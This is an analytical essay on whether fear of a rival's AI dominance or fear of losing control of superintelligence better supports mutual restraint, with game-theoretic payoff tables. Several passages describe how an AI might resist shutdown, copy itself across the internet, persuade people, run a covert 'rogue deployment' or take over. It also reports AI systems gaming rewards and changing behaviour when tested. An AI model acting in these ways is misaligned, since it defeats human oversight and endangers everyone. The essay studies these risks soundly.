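# Fear of Rival Dominance and Fear of Losing Control as Grounds for AI Restraint

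## The two fears and the ideas needed to compare them

Governments competing in artificial intelligence (AI) have two reasons to want a rival's most advanced project stopped. Fear of rival dominance is the fear that a rival will build a superintelligence, keep control of it and use it to rule or destroy one's own state. Fear of losing control is the fear that a superintelligence, whoever builds it, will act against its makers and everyone else and be impossible to stop. Writers on AI and security have discussed both fears since at least 2014, in recent years mostly with the United States and China in mind. The fears rest on opposite forecasts about whether the builder will keep control, so a policy that reduces one may leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

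Suppose a state's intelligence service learns that a rival is about to let its AI systems design their own successors. Thousands of copies will run experiments around the clock, and the best result will become the next model and take over the work. The head of government consults a defence minister and a science adviser, who both recommend stopping the project, but for different reasons. The minister expects the project to succeed. Within a year or two, the rival's leaders will have a system that plans better than any general staff and may be able to find every missile submarine at sea, and they will use it to dictate terms. The adviser expects the rival's engineers to lose control of the system, which will then be as dangerous to the rival's own capital as to any other.

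A second report then gives good evidence that the rival's engineers have learned to keep such systems obedient. The adviser is relieved, but the minister is even more alarmed, because the minister fears an obedient superintelligence in the rival's hands. If the evidence had pointed the other way, the adviser would have pressed harder for action, and the minister might have been content to let the project collapse until the adviser explained how dangerous that could be. Real officials would presumably have some of each fear, in proportions that change with the news.

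### Superintelligence, advantage and control

A superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, including those that decide military and economic power. A system that outdid the best people in weapons design, code-breaking, finance and diplomacy would qualify, but a chess engine does not, because it excels at only one task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the term for an AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

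A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival and keep that position. A state that could destroy all other nuclear forces before they launched, and could keep doing so, would have one. Domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, since several states can already devastate the world but none can rule it.

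Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a state such a lead only under two conditions. The leap in capability would have to be very fast, because rivals could otherwise keep pace or interfere in time. It would also have to break nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still retaliate can still refuse demands. If AI spread through economies as gradually as industrial machinery did, they argue, other states could probably maintain rough military parity. Whether superintelligence could break nuclear deterrence is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whose view Rendall and colleagues report, thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

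Loss of control means that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend and that they can no longer correct it or switch it off. The AI need not be malicious. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. They add that trying to switch the AI off might not work, because a system can pursue almost any goal better if it stays on, and a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it alone. The likelihood of any of this remains controversial. In a 2023 expert survey they cite, forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043.

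The rival in the example is about to begin an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement, so that progress speeds up further progress. This prospect worries both the minister and the adviser. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, and that the theoretical risk of losing control is also highest when growth is fast. Anyone who strongly believes the minister's forecast therefore has some reason to take the adviser's seriously.

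### Attacks, threats and promises

A preventive strike is meant to stop a future shift in power or danger. A pre-emptive strike targets an enemy the striker believes is about to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the standard example of prevention, and its raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual, though contested, example of pre-emption. The AI literature does not always observe this distinction. Katzke and Futerman use "preemptive" for an attack on data centres and chip factories before a superintelligence exists, but such an attack is preventive because the striker is acting on what the rival might do later.

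A state that would rather not strike can threaten to strike instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, defines deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025) as making an action less attractive by attaching bad consequences to it. The deterring state sets a red line, an act that it says or implies will trigger its response. The threat can deter only if the other side believes that the state is able to carry it out and willing to accept the consequences of doing so.

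Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. In deterrence by denial, the other side expects its action to fail. MIRI's example is a state that arms an ally so that an invasion is less likely to succeed. In deterrence by punishment, the other side expects to end up worse off even if the action succeeds, as when a state threatens economic sanctions in response to military aggression. In the case of AI, threatening to wreck a rival's training runs is denial, while threatening to cut off its trade or hit targets unrelated to AI is punishment.

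A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later. This is called the commitment problem. A country whose army will double in ten years may sincerely promise to respect its neighbour's border, but the neighbour knows it will have no way to enforce the promise. In AI, the corresponding promise is a pledge of non-domination, in which the leading state promises not to use a decisive advantage against the survival of others. The state may still build a superintelligence, and the pledge restricts only what it does with one. The minister might at least ask for such a pledge, but the adviser would see no point in it, because the leaders who gave it would not be deciding what the machine does.

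### Two dilemmas

Whether two states can both hold back depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Two fishing fleets that share a stock are in this position if each lands more by fishing hard, whether or not the other holds back, but the stock collapses when both do it. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to defect otherwise. Two hunters can bring down a deer only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each stays at his post as long as he trusts the other to do the same.

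The two games can differ in a single payoff. Suppose each state gets 3 points if both hold back, 1 if both build, and 0 if it holds back while the other builds. If building alone is worth 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does better by building whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or builds (1 against 0). If building alone is worth only 2, a state that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too (3 against 2). It will still build if it expects its rival to build (1 against 0), so suspicion alone can start a race that neither state wants.

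The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma if each state would rather be the only one to build a superintelligence than have nobody build one, and a trust dilemma if each prefers the reverse. Scholars disagree about which it is. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma because, they argue, racing endangers the racer through war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, use the words "prisoner's dilemma" in the title of their 2025 study.

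### Where the question came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out both fears in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One chapter concerns the decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a lead sufficient for complete world domination. The book also compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The Oxford Martin School's page on the book reproduces this comparison.

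Readers soon tested the idea of a decisive advantage against historical cases. In the online reading group that Katja Grace (2014) led in *Superintelligence 7*, one participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the conquests depended heavily on disease and large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined the discussion years later, answered that an AI would have local allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. If Kokotajlo is right, the two fears may be hard to tell apart from outside, because a rival that seems to be winning may already have lost control of its AI.

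The same readers argued over the American atomic monopoly after 1945. One thought the United States could have used its first bombs to dominate the world. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third drew on Bostrom's point that a government would probably refuse even odds of hegemony or destruction, whereas an AI that was less averse to risk might accept them. Since the United States never tried, we cannot tell from this episode whether its advantage was decisive. But a government did hold a frightening lead without using it to the full. This is some reassurance to those who fear a rival government's dominance, but very little to those who fear losing control of an AI, which might not share a government's caution.

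Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning the AI industry for some twenty years, based a policy proposal solely on the fear of losing control. Shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky (2023) used a *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, to demand an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that member countries should be ready to destroy a violator's data centre by airstrike. He argued that a superintelligence "can have no true owner", so it would make no difference which country built one, and China had to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

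A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, plainly stated the other fear, that a rival would become dominant. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, that the free world's survival was at stake in the race, and that it should therefore stay ahead. Aschenbrenner also considered the danger of losing control. As Rendall and colleagues recount, he favored a lead partly because the United States could use some of it to work on safety. Yudkowsky thought any such race was foolish, no matter who led it.

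*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, rivals answer a bid for AI dominance with sabotage. In a sentence that MIRI quotes, the paper combines the two fears by directing this threat at states "seeking an AI monopoly while risking a loss of control". The minister fears the monopoly and the adviser fears the loss of control, but a project can present either danger without the other. A government might seek a monopoly with every safeguard in place, or run a reckless project without seeking to rule anybody.

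### AI in late 2026

No superintelligence exists as of December 2026, but AI agents now play a crucial part in engineering new AI, and their makers are automating more of the research. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded in its June *Progress Report* (2026) that agents working inside such companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. In November METR published an estimate of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz's own naive extrapolation puts a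 full intelligence recursion, also called recursive self-improvement (RSI), less than a year away.

The doubling is an estimate with wide margins. METR spent eleven weeks on the study and interviewed roughly fifteen employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and METR only tentatively put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80 per cent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

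These details matter to the minister and the adviser, who have to decide whether their rival has begun a recursion. Even an invited reviewer finds it hard to say when a developer has crossed such a line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement with far less access, when war might depend on the answer.

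The alternative to a race is mutual restraint, in which each rival slows down or refrains from building superintelligence, either because the other does or on condition that it does. Both officials might sign such an agreement. The minister would sign to keep the rival from winning, but would still wonder whether a secret project could win. The adviser would sign believing there was nothing to win. The question is which of these fears would produce lasting restraint if it governed policy in the rival governments, and which would lead one of them to war.

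## How bad it is to lose the race, compared with losing control

A government that holds back from building a superintelligence risks letting a rival build one and use it to rule. If it goes ahead, it risks losing control of its own system. The choice depends partly on which disaster is worse, and people disagree about that. Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, preferred slavery to even a chance of human extinction. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view, and several recent writers on AI treat the two disasters as equally bad for the state concerned. Each disaster also comes in several forms, some far worse than others.

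### Who would survive

In the mildest defeat, a state loses its rank as a great power. Britain lost that rank after 1945, and its people went on to live longer and richer lives. A heavier defeat ends the regime, as happened to Germany and Japan in 1945, yet most of their people survived, and within about a decade West Germany and Japan were governing themselves again. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney calls both outcomes near-total disempowerment. By this definition, China is disempowered if the Communist Party falls or if the People's Republic merely stops being a great power. A party leader is unlikely to see these as equally bad, and an ordinary Chinese citizen might not greatly fear the second.

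Those who most fear an authoritarian victory imagine a permanent defeat. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dictatorship in which millions of robots police the population, AI systems loyal to the dictator assess every citizen for dissent, and near-perfect lie detectors expose the disloyal. Because the dictator would no longer need soldiers and policemen who might turn on him, coups and popular revolts would stop being a danger. A critical essay, *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, quotes a similar warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about a "global totalitarian dictatorship" in which the state has access to everything anyone says or does.

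Most people would presumably survive even this defeat, though that isn't guaranteed. Aschenbrenner also imagines the leading state using biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their view of losing control in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rendall and colleagues cite the book for one step in the argument. Training rewards an AI for its behaviour, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour, and its trainers largely cannot tell which goal the system has acquired. In conditions unlike those of its training, it may behave quite differently. If it is then too powerful for people to stop, they may die simply because it uses up resources they need.

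Humanity could also survive but lose power. Rendall and colleagues write that an escaped superintelligence might itself end up at the top of the international hierarchy, in the place a victorious state would otherwise hold. Life under it could be tolerable or terrible, depending on its goals. They report a suggestion that it might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational, but they doubt this because philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings converge on the same moral truths, and because a machine that recognised those truths might not act on them. Unlike a human tyrant, a machine might not need breathable air or a harvest, so it would have less reason to preserve the conditions that keep its subjects alive.

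### Whether anyone could undo it

Empires have always fallen eventually, so the case for treating foreign rule as permanent, like extinction, rests on a claim about technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the claim that, beyond some point, the leader in AI could maintain or even increase its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. In a 2024 essay that Katzke and Futerman quote, Amodei expressed the same idea as a hope that democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, leading to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but Russia kept its nuclear arsenal and later went to war to regain influence. An eternal 1991 would rule out such a recovery, and Katzke and Futerman think language like this gives Beijing and Moscow clear reason to worry.

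A lead might not last that long. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues survey expect espionage to make it short-lived. Technological superiority also does not reliably bring political control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the United States had unquestionable technological dominance over its enemies in Vietnam and over the Taliban, and lost both wars.

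A permanent dictatorship would also need its AI to stay obedient forever. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI which starts out sharing its makers' aims may not keep them. A regime that relied on a superintelligence for three centuries would run that risk the whole time, and its rule might end with the AI out of control. Loss of control is probably harder to undo than a dictatorship, even if people survive it. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop such a system would come before it reached superintelligence.

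### Rulers and citizens

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, argued in 2023 that a threat of human extinction is a national security threat in the ordinary sense, because no state can exist without people. Realists hold that states put their own survival first. If so, Sears reasoned, states should eliminate threats to humanity, and their failure to do so is a problem for realism.

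Katzke and Futerman accept only the first half of this argument. A state might recognize the danger of extinction and still leave it in place, because removing it would expose the state to a likelier danger, such as conquest. They model a state that cares above all about its survival. For such a state, being at an adversary's total mercy is already the worst possible outcome, as bad as extinction. Delaney reaches nearly the same position, writing that if an American superintelligence escaped and took over, this would be "no better for China" than American dominance, which leaves open whether it would be worse.

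Treating the two losses as equally bad makes sense for a state, considered as something that either exists or does not, but it makes less sense for the people who live there. According to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton said of the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the earth's atmosphere that it was better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind. He preferred certain enslavement to even a chance of extinction. Katzke and Futerman call this an extreme position and think the case for cooperation does not depend on it. But one need not go as far as Compton to think that a billion people are better off living under a foreign government than dead.

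Leaders may not regard losing control as worse than losing the race. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, the MAIM proposal recalls the slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that loss of sovereignty counts as worse than shared destruction in an AI race, so the prospect of shared destruction no longer deters anyone. Leaders also have a selfish reason to think this way. If their regime falls, they may lose office, freedom or life whether the cause is a rival's victory or a loss of control, so they have little personal reason to prefer the outcome that spares the population.

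Citizens can also lose when their own state wins. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage at home as abroad, so a coup would be far more likely to succeed. As the critical essay on AI and nationalism notes, Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's AI-enabled repression, so a dissident in Beijing might have most to fear from a Chinese victory.

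### Could a superintelligence subdue a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and cites the 1991 Gulf War as a precedent. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons twenty or thirty years more advanced destroyed it in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with tens of thousands for Iraq. Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could have the same effect. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He thinks even a lead of a few months might be decisive if progress were fast enough.

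James Fearon gives a detailed reply in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. He argues that to escape retaliation, a state needs either a first strike that destroys every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would require thousands of steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. If a thousand independent steps each had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the chance that all would succeed would be only about 37 per cent. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds without realistic tests.

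The defender has many options. It can multiply decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its plans at random so that no machine can predict them. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could move its missile submarines to Lake Baikal and the United States could use Lake Superior. A perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that agents had already smuggled into the attacker's country, the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

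Fearon's example of this protection is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that an intense conflict between nuclear powers resembles an auction more than a wrestling match. The side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can hold out against a much stronger opponent, and a regime fighting for its survival will accept a very high risk. If Fearon is right, a nuclear state that loses the race may lose wealth, influence and some marginal territory but will keep its independence, though states without nuclear weapons have no such protection.

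Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, also of the Carnegie Endowment, largely agree. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect, Winter-Levy told Rodriguez, that they sometimes collide underwater. An attacker would have to find all of them at once, and since one can carry as many as 200 warheads, a single survivor would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Winter-Levy does see a danger that states may be vulnerable for a time if AI improves faster than they can adapt their forces. Though rivals would notice a country filling the sea with sensors, they might miss its use of AI to better analyze data it already collected.

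AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly. The defenders Fearon describes have many good options but need time to use them, and a sudden intelligence recursion might not give them enough. The attacker would be short of time too. Winter-Levy doubts that any military could adopt a new technology overnight, revise its doctrine and prepare an attack that left no room for error.

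Engineering detail cannot settle the matter if a superintelligence can do things that nobody has thought of. Fearon admits to having no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but objects that sensible discussion of policy becomes impossible if one can credit the machine with any power at all. Racing to acquire such powers would also make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. Rendall and colleagues reply that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm them might be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them. Both points are fair, but neither provides a way to estimate how likely it is that a superintelligence would have such powers.

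Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops a superintelligence. This is an estimate of what China will believe, and that belief could be wrong. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that as disarming strikes become more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume a greater risk of losing its weapons, so nuclear states could come to fear AI well before it was capable of subduing them.

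### How likely is a catastrophic loss of control?

Opinion on loss of control is at least as divided. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis "extremely incorrect". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) rejects the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. But by September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that work on the risks, including loss of control, could keep up. The same essay also warns that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers.

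The 2023 expert survey on power-seeking AI leaves the risk of losing control uncertain, because such an AI might emerge and still fail to overpower anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote a review of the evidence from the same year, in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none. Evidence of misbehaviour has since grown. Rendall and colleagues cite reports from 2026 on AI systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, and they note that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. These findings show that training does not reliably give a system the aims its makers intended, but they do not show whether people could stop a far more capable system.

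In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) doubts Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and asks why the United States should expect to keep control of AI if it becomes strong enough to outweigh industry, alliances and everything else that makes a country powerful. Katzke and Futerman make the related point that a machine able to overwhelm the armies of great powers can, if it escapes, also overwhelm the army of the state that built it.

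Fearon's doubts about dominance are much less reassuring when applied to an AI that nobody controls, a subject on which Fearon claims no considered view. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening cities, and software that has copied itself across the internet has no cities to lose. Such an AI also would not have to disarm anyone before doing harm. Fearon expects advanced AI to make biological weapons easier to build, and a pathogen can kill the people of a nuclear state without disabling its missiles.

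### Ten per cent against twenty

Katzke and Futerman use a numerical example to show why a state might race even though it recognises the danger of extinction. In the example, the United States is about to develop a superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it abstains, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, ending in either lost control or Chinese dominance. Their model treats these two outcomes as equally bad for the United States, so it races because doing so lowers its chance of disaster from 20 to 10 per cent.

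Now suppose that lost control is worse than foreign rule, and that China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of anything it built. Abstaining then leads to lost control in 2 per cent of cases (a tenth of 20) and to foreign rule in 18 per cent. Racing leads to lost control in 10 per cent. Give foreign rule a badness of 1 and lost control a badness of *L*. The expected badness is 0.10*L* for racing and 0.02*L* + 0.18 for abstaining. Racing is therefore the worse choice when 0.08*L* exceeds 0.18, or when lost control is more than 2.25 times as bad as foreign rule. Someone who shares Compton's values and expects lost control to mean extinction would put the ratio far above 2.25 and hold back, while a leader who considers the two disasters equally bad would go ahead.

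The calculation assumes that racing eliminates the rival's chance of building a superintelligence, and that a rival that built one and kept control of it would always go on to rule. Delaney questions the second assumption, because even a state sure of victory might prefer trade to a damaging confrontation, especially if a few enemy missiles might survive. Small changes to the assumptions change the threshold a lot.

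| Assumption changed | If the state races | If it abstains | Racing is wrong once *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% lost control | 2% lost control, 18% foreign rule | 2.25 |
| The rival has a 50% chance of building | 10% lost control | 5% lost control, 45% foreign rule | 9 |
| Haste doubles the state's own risk | 20% lost control | 2% lost control, 18% foreign rule | 1 |
| Racing only halves the rival's chance of building first | 10% lost control, 9% foreign rule | 2% lost control, 18% foreign rule | 1.125 |
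| A rival that keeps control rules only half the time | 10% lost control | 2% lost control, 9% foreign rule | 1.125 |
| The rival is certain to build | 10% lost control | 10% lost control, 90% foreign rule | No value |

In the last row the state should race however terrible lost control may be, because abstaining does nothing to prevent it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this situation formally and contrasts it with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it fails and *I* is a loss the attacker suffers either way. Leaving *I* aside, if *D* is 100 and the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 100. If the chance of success is one in ten, it must be worth more than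 900. Doubling the damage doubles both figures, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the stronger the reason to wait. In the model of the AI race, waiting leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged and hands dominance to the rival, so even a government that fears losing control above everything else has no reason to hold back unless it can get the rival to hold back too.

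## What each fear does to the payoffs

If a government will hold back only when its rival does, its decision depends on what the rival stands to gain by racing. The minister pictures a prize that one state takes from the other, while the adviser pictures a disaster that strikes both, so their payoff tables describe different games. Published models of the AI race combine the two in different ways, which accounts for much of the disagreement in their conclusions.

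### A prize that one side takes from the other

From the late 1980s, scholars of international relations argued over whether states judge an agreement by what they gain from it (absolute gain) or by whether they gain more than their partners (relative gain). Suppose a trade treaty would raise one country's income by 3 per cent and its rival's by 5 per cent. Both would be richer, but the first country might still refuse to sign if it expected the rival to spend the difference on its army. Realists such as Joseph Grieco held that this worry often prevents cooperation.

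Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, partly agreed. He argued that concern for relative gains does impede cooperation between two states, and gives scholars a good reason to treat international politics as a prisoner's dilemma. But it matters much less if the states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still when more than two states are involved. Robert Powell (1991) attributed the concern to states' circumstances rather than their preferences. In his model, cooperation collapses when a state would lose so little by fighting that it could use its gains to attack later, and becomes feasible again when it would lose too much. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal had avoided the realist case through his assumptions instead of confronting it,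 and that Powell's model left out other reasons for states to care who gains more.

A race for superintelligence looks like a hard case for cooperation by both Snidal's and Powell's standards, because it has two leading contenders and the winner might be able to use its gain to attack the other. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, attacking would remain too dangerous, and by Powell's reasoning a nuclear state should worry less about a rival's lead.

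Some goods are relative by nature. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of India accepting the status quo in a dispute with China. China kept what it had, India got less than it wanted, and any goodwill that followed did not change who held what. A decisive strategic advantage is an extreme case, since only one state can hold it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the minister's fear as a formula. Each state's security equals its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", a positive number that measures how much the rival's capability reduces the state's security. If safety work slows progress, a state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, so both states do less safety work than would be best for the world. The paper calls this a prisoner's dilemma. The formula has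 no term for catastrophe because the paper treats domination as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a prospective one. Since the payoffs leave out loss of control, they give neither state a reason to stop.

### A disaster that both sides share

If either state loses control of its AI, both states' payoffs fall, in the simplest case by the same amount whoever caused it. Similarly, two tenants in a wooden house may each want a bigger stove, but a fire started by either stove will burn both their homes.

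A government that cared only about the margin between itself and its rival would have no reason to fear such a disaster, because the margin is zero whether both states prosper equally or both perish. Few governments can really think this way, but the closer one comes to doing so, the less weight it will give the adviser's warnings.

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published study. Two states each choose once whether to race to build a superintelligence or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. A state that wins the race and keeps control of the superintelligence gets 100. If both hold back, no one builds it, both stay independent, and each gets 60. A state ruled by its rival gets 10, and if control is lost, both get 0. If either or both race, control is lost with probability *p*. If both race and control is kept, each has an even chance of winning.

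If the rival holds back, a state that also holds back gets 60. A state that races gets 100 if control holds, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, and 0 otherwise, so it gets 100(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than 60 when *p* is below 0.4, so mutual restraint is stable only if *p* is above 0.4.

Now suppose the rival races. If the state holds back, it ends up ruled by the rival whenever the rival keeps control, so its expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*). If it races too and control holds, it is equally likely to win (100) or be ruled (10), so its expected payoff is 55(1 − *p*). Racing is therefore the better response to a racing rival at every *p* below 1.

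| Chance of lost control | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 60 | 44 | 8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 60 | 60 | 33 | 6 | Borderline |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 27.5 | 5 | Trust dilemma |
| 80% | 20 | 60 | 11 | 2 | Trust dilemma |

At 20 per cent, each state prefers to race whatever the other does, and both end up with 44 when they could have had 60 by holding back together. At 50 per cent, a state that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, so fear of losing control has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Both states may still race, because a state that expects its rival to race gets 27.5 by racing and only 5 by holding back.

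The threshold of 40 per cent depends on the scores. A government that shared Arthur Compton's horror of extinction might score lost control far below zero. At −100, racing alone is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which falls below 60 once *p* passes 20 per cent. At −900, the threshold is 4 per cent. Concern for relative gains raises the threshold. Suppose each state subtracts half its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 30 and racing alone 95(1 − *p*), so restraint is better only if *p* is above 68 per cent. If each subtracts all of its rival's payoff, mutual restraint is worth nothing, and racing alone is better at any *p* below 1.

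The payoff for being ruled does not affect the comparison between racing alone and mutual restraint. A state that races while its rival holds back is in no danger of foreign rule, and is tempted by the prize of winning. If winning were worth only 60, the same as mutual restraint, racing alone would be worth 60(1 − *p*), and the slightest risk of losing control would make restraint stable. So a government that dreads a rival's rule but has no wish to rule others can also be in a trust dilemma, though it has to be very sure that its rival will hold back.

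### How sure of the rival a state must be

Let *q* be one government's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. At *p* = 0.5, holding back is worth 60 if the rival does the same and 5 if it does not, or 60*q* + 5(1 − *q*) on average. Racing is worth 50*q* + 27.5(1 − *q*). Holding back is at least as good as racing when 10*q* is at least 22.5(1 − *q*), or when *q* is at least 22.5/32.5, about 69 per cent.

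At *p* = 0.8 the same comparison gives 9/49, or 18 per cent. Misplaced trust now lowers the state's payoff only from 11 to 2, because the rival's race will probably end in disaster whatever the state does. Starting an unnecessary race lowers it from 60 to 20. The state can therefore hold back even if it thinks the rival is probably cheating.

The more a government fears foreign rule, the more confident it must be that its rival is holding back before it will do the same. A government that believes "Better dead than Red" might score foreign rule at −50, below lost control. At *p* = 0.5, holding back alone is then worth −25 and a joint race 12.5, and the confidence it needs rises from 69 to 79 per cent. The state that wants only security needs even more confidence if it thinks the machines are fairly safe. With winning worth 60, foreign rule 10 and a 5 per cent chance of lost control, it must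 be at least 89 per cent sure. Two such states could both hold back, but a bad intelligence report could end their restraint.

These calculations also assume that both governments estimate the danger alike. Suppose one puts the chance of losing control at 20 per cent and the other at 80. The less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one can foresee this, so it compares a payoff of 11 for racing with 2 for staying out. Both race, even though one of them thinks the race will probably end in catastrophe. If only one government is convinced that superintelligence is uncontrollable, its conviction will not produce mutual restraint.

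### When a second racer adds to the danger

The illustration has so far given a joint race the same risk as a lone one. This probably understates the risk of a joint race, because competitors have reason to skimp on safety, as Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in an early model of AI competition. Suppose a lone race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in lost control and a joint race 70 per cent. Holding back alone is still worth 5, but a joint race is now worth 55 × 0.3, or 16.5. Racing is still the better response to a rival that races, but the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back before it does the same falls from 69 to 53 per cent.

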